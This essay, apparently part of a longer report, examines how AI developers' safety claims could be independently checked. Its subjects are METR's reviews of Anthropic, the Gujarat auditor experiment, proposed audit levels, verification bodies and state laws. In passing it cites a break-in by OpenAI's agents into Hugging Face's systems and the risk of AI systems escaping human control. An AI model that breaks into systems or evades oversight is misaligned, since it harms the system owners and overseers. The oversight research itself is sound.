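In a September essay, Gyges, who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, argued that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

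Gyges relies mostly on METR's own disclosures to assess its independence. METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the standard for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Job moves between the companies and METR add to these ties. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move from Anthropic to METR days before Gyges's essay.

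It isn't obvious which way these ties would bias METR. Benton wrote that AI companies were on course to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society, which does not suggest a wish to protect a former employer. A reviewer with such ties might exaggerate the danger, or share an unnoticed assumption with Anthropic's safety staff. Few people have the necessary skills without having worked at a developer or alongside its staff, so a rule as strict as the one for accountants would exclude many of the qualified reviewers. A milder rule could bar new recruits from reviewing their former employer for a year or two.

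METR's published findings look independent. It objected to Anthropic's claim of unanimity in the survey, and in November it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company had publicly placed itself below. But in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 it also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. The risk may have been low, but a lenient reviewer would have reached the same conclusion. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody expected a low risk to lead to one within months.

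METR's funding is a weaker reason to doubt its independence. It charges developers nothing, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It depends on developers much more for access. Of the 15 entries in its list of model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR occasionally tests other models after release without the developer's help, but it can't study unreleased models that way. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR would keep its funding but lose most of its best evidence.

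The complaint about staff can be checked against the staffing Bot Mutiny reports for METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. At 40 hours a week, it comes to $2.5 \times 11 \times 40 = 1{,}100$ hours, a little over a quarter of what the NRC's assessment team spent on site at Maine Yankee. That was probably adequate, because METR was answering one question about research speed, while the NRC team was inspecting a whole power station. It would not have been enough for the much larger job Amodei had described, which included checking a company's safety commitments and training processes. Six people are an improvement, and METR has money to hire more.

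Gyges is clearly right about authority. The NRC cut Maine Yankee's permitted power 30 days after the anonymous letter arrived. When METR concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, it could only publish that view. Anthropic delayed training its next model at the end of November, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and there is no evidence that METR's finding did.

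METR has never claimed such authority. It said earlier that its priority was to develop the science of evaluation for governments, companies or other auditors to use. Gyges's suspicion about Anthropic's motives also looks less plausible now. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators as one of five proposed elements of legislation. A company that only wanted to avoid outside control would have little reason to ask lawmakers to require such evaluators.

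### Evidence before audits

Ajeya Cotra of METR has a different worry about the plan, and argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor compares a claim with a standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and the companies' claims on the subject are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wants outside groups to act more like scientists by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

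Publication has three benefits in this argument. Companies learn from one another's public reports, because legal and social barriers make it hard for rivals to share details in private. Scientists outside the industry, who don't gain from faster development as employees do, can join the discussion. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, because nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator investigated carefully or went easy on the company.

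METR's experience with Anthropic supports much of this. In the 2025 pilot, METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. In 2026, METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on reasonable choices of method. An auditor who had to certify that the figure was below two would have had no agreed procedure to follow. The NRC, by contrast, could judge the vendors' calculations against a fixed temperature limit and experiments.

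At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Solaiman also said that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Results also depend on the software around a model, since a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one.

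Still, ordinary auditors could already verify some of what developers tell the public. An inspector with access to the logs could check whether the biological-weapons filters run on every platform, and could have discovered the contractor gap, without any theory of AI risk. Auditors could also confirm how many employees gave a particular answer in a survey, or whether a company ran a test it said it had run. Cotra accepts that auditing is a valuable role. Companies could open these simpler claims to auditors now, while researchers work out how to measure the harder ones.

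Cotra cites METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems as an example of openness. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes that a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as its authors. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, does not allow outside readers to do this.

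### What secrecy protects

Anthropic says it withholds some evidence because it would help malicious users, and other evidence, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong for biological weapons, where examples of attacks that nearly got past the filters would help the next attacker.

Redactions of evidence about research speed are a harder case because commercial interest and public safety both favour them. Faster rivals would hurt Anthropic's business, and Anthropic says faster AI progress is dangerous. In 2025, METR was able to review each redaction and report that publishing the material would have added little to transparency or safety, or would have done harm. In November 2026, some of the redacted material was so sensitive that METR had trouble describing what had been removed.

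Giving outside reviewers confidential access adds a security risk, because each reviewer is another possible source of leaks. In August 2026 METR disclosed that, earlier in the year, attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. These two incidents are a reason to keep reviewers on company laptops, as Anthropic does, and to limit what they can take away. They have little bearing on how much a finished report should reveal.

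Who decides what is sensitive matters more than the list of categories. METR may say that it disagrees with a redaction, but Anthropic's decision stands, and readers can't assess the dispute without seeing the text. A third party with access to the full text, such as a government body or a panel that both sides had chosen, could rule on disputed passages without making them public. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, such as by helping to pay them and protecting their access and independence.

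## Proposals for independent review that the developer does not control

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their outside reviewers and can end the arrangement at any time. With only a handful of AI cases, it is hard to tell how much this affects the reviewers' conclusions. Economists have tested the same question at several hundred factories in India.

### Who pays the pollution auditor

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that took the choice of auditor away from the factory.

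Under the old system's strict rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But in the experiment, factories that kept the old system paid about $480 for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

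The trial lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible factories around two large cities. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned more.

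A 20% chance that a reading will be repeated is a stronger deterrent than it may seem, because the risk of being checked grows with each falsified reading. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance of escaping every check is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but in repeat measurements, 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

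The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on the factories that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off their electricity. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour because the regulator was likely to act on them, and no regulator is prepared to act on METR's findings in the same way.

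The researchers made all the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on one another, because repeat checks alone would be a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor more business. The reform cost around $1,300 per factory, and they tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the checkers might start colluding with the auditors over time.

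### Measuring the same thing twice

The Gujarat checkers could catch false readings because they used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, at the same outlets. AI evaluators have no equivalent set of shared methods. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Nearly all the results lacked at least one setting that another team would need to reproduce them.

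An accuracy bonus would be unfair under these conditions because two honest evaluators can easily get different scores, as METR and Anthropic may have done on the same AI research tasks.

AI evaluators have an advantage over pollution auditors because a saved copy of a model stays the same, while a factory's wastewater changes from day to day. If a developer keeps that copy and records the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget it used in testing, another team can run the same test on the same model. The two scores should then differ only by chance, and anyone can calculate the likely size of that difference.

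A rerun of this kind would expose a misreported score but not weak elicitation, because the second team would copy the same weak set-up. To find out how much ability the developer missed, the checker also has to look for a better set-up and compare the scores it produces with the developer's.

Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, while frontier AI has a few developers and not many more qualified evaluators. An evaluator may need months to learn how a company's systems work, so choosing a new one at random every year would waste much of that effort. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. The company still could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

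### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside auditors to verify an AI developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

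Independent reviewers would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. A test of a single model can be accurate and still give a false picture of the risk. For example, no test of Claude's abilities would have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors.

Audits differ in how much their readers can rely on them, so the plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

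- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information. The auditor takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and looks at risks across the company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 leave progressively fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important.

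In the earlier hypothetical case, a developer reported that its model had completed 45 of 100 hacking tasks. An AAL-1 auditor might confirm that the model it received completes about 45 of the tasks. An AAL-2 auditor might also look at how many other runs the developer made and how much work went into the tools. Only an AAL-4 auditor could be sure that the developer had not supplied a weakened model or doctored the records.

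Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible without further research, so for now no auditor could rule out deception by a determined developer. This limit may matter less than it seems, because neither the missing break sizes at Maine Yankee nor the gap in Anthropic's filters appears to have been deliberate. An auditor with AAL-2 access would have had a fair chance of finding either.

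Depending on the level and scope of the audit, auditors might examine a model's internals, its training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of safety decisions, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though the review would be less independent if the company under audit had built that system.

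The plan is less definite about money. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat results suggest settling the payment question first, because the old system there already had certificates, limits on repeat business and penalties for false reports, and auditors still filed false reports.

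A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the system and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. The government would have final approval of the new body's standards. Several contributors to the plan work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get work from such a scheme, though being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

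### An evaluator the company cannot choose

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues discuss how to set up licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets specified requirements. They fear capture, in which an industry comes to control the people who are supposed to check it, and their proposal centres on payment.

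Payment is a familiar way for a company to influence its reviewers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

A pooled fund would not prevent capture through shared ideas, which can happen because evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same circles.

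Kalkar and colleagues object to reviews on companies' terms even when the reviewer is honest. If the developer's priorities determine the questions, access, methods and what counts as good evidence, an evaluator can be formally independent and still only answer the developer's questions. They see the growing use of embedded evaluators as part of this problem. They also criticise a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and most harm from AI falls far below that level.

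Under one proposal, a public or non-profit oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified to review new models for a particular type of risk, such as biological risks. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, then choose the evaluator for each review and pay it. The company could object to the choice because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it could not name a replacement.

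Before testing starts, the evaluator would record the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence it needs. The evaluator could change the plan later, but would have to document and justify the change. This would make it harder to decide what a score means only after seeing it, a common weakness of the 2025 system cards.

If the company refuses to hand something over, it must suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. An evaluator that still lacks what it needs can report that the evidence is insufficient, so a company cannot pass by withholding information. The fund pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of work, whatever the result. It also keeps a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block. An evaluator may not sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates.

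A binding arbitrator would fill a real gap, since Anthropic now has the last word on what METR must redact.

Under the proposal, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get only a structured statement of the scope, result and limits, along with anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations. Limiting public detail is sensible for biological weapons, but for research speed, scientists outside the industry might see even less of the argument than METR was able to publish in November, and would have to trust the oversight body instead.

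Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to examine ordinary uses of AI, such as a tutoring program in a school, and argue that designing the institutions for both purposes from the start is more efficient. They may be right about the institutions, but few people can judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and a broader system would compete for some of them. Two members of the team run a project that tests AI in everyday conditions, so they have an interest in the broader system.

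Most of the bodies in this design do not exist yet. Even when they do, an evaluator's findings would only be evidence, and a regulator, court, insurer or customer would decide what to do about them.

### What developers had promised

Developers could commit to some of this voluntarily, but few had done so by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The team published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

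Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%.

One criterion asked whether the company had a process for outsiders to repeat its capability evaluations or carry them out instead.

| Company | Score for outside replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% |
| OpenAI, Amazon | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% |
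| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA | 0% |

On this scale, 50% means a moderately developed commitment with important gaps, and 10% means the company barely mentions the subject. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Promises of external audits were more common, though their scope varied. Anthropic scored 75% for committing to a review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 without checking whether their answers supported the company's conclusion.

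The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues scored an older version of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and the company has since promised METR greater independence. They disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the policy of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third overall.

### What the law requires

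Most of the laws passed so far require developers only to publish information about outside review. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

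California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a promise to "consider" an outside test is much harder to break than a promise to commission one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similarly safe to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The developer appoints the evaluator, so a conflict of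 interest remains even when outsiders test the model.

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Kalkar and colleagues report that its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit covering catastrophic risk every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer. The audits would presumably cover capability estimates, but the law's value will depend on whether auditors rerun tests or mostly read documents.

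Other states have begun to license or study independent verifiers without requiring developers to use them.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Must an outsider check the developer's estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes for signatories, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | No, publication is enough |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | No, publication is enough |
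| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | No, the state approves verifiers |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | No, a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | No, the state will study the idea |

Connecticut lets companies that pass verification use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, which may encourage them to volunteer. Because a pass is worth money, companies are also more tempted to look for an easy verifier, so much depends on how carefully the state chooses its five verifiers.

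Two proposals in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June has a similar schedule, but it would override some state AI laws and protect verifiers from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. Immunity might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it would remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

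### Cost, delay, leaks and the shortage of experts

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and Kalkar and colleagues propose similar fees for AI companies, set on a sliding scale. They would require an independent evaluation only where the possible harm justifies one. Brundage and colleagues limit their plan to systems no more than a year behind the best. Anthropic's deal with Accenture suggests that the largest developers can afford independent review.

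Delay is harder to avoid. METR's last assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months. At that pace, a developer audited once a year would release about six models between audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, respond to major events such as a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the rest automatically. A finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version and use of a system, and reassess it after an update. This rule makes it harder to rely on an old result when judging a new model, but it requires many more reviews.

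Proponents respond to the worry about leaks by arguing that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Under the November proposal, someone other than the developer would check evaluators' security, evaluators would read restricted material in controlled environments, and those who mishandled it could lose their licence. But Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection is enough. Companies would be reluctant to grant access if the protections were too weak, but could use overly strict ones to withhold evidence. The comparison with financial auditors is only partly reassuring, because stolen model weights could do far more harm than leaked accounts.

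The shortage of experts limits all the other proposals, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and reviewers would make it worse at first. Kalkar and colleagues propose training, certificates and practical tests. As in some forensic laboratories, an organiser could add test cases to an evaluator's ordinary work without revealing which cases were real. The unannounced repeats in Gujarat worked on the same principle. However, no institution yet certifies AI evaluators, and creating one will require some of the scarce experts.

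Standards could also be set too early. A law that defined a safe model in early 2025 by its scores on the usual biology question sets would have been out of date within months, because models were already outgrowing those tests. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in duties as researchers validate the methods, and would require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists. Brundage and colleagues, who worry that audits could become box-ticking, would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge.

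When evaluators are free to invent a new test for each model, their work is difficult for anyone else to check. Lawmakers could avoid some of this problem by setting rules for the parts that will not go out of date, such as who chooses the evaluator, how long a developer must keep a copy of the tested model, and which runs it has to record. They could still let evaluators choose the tests.
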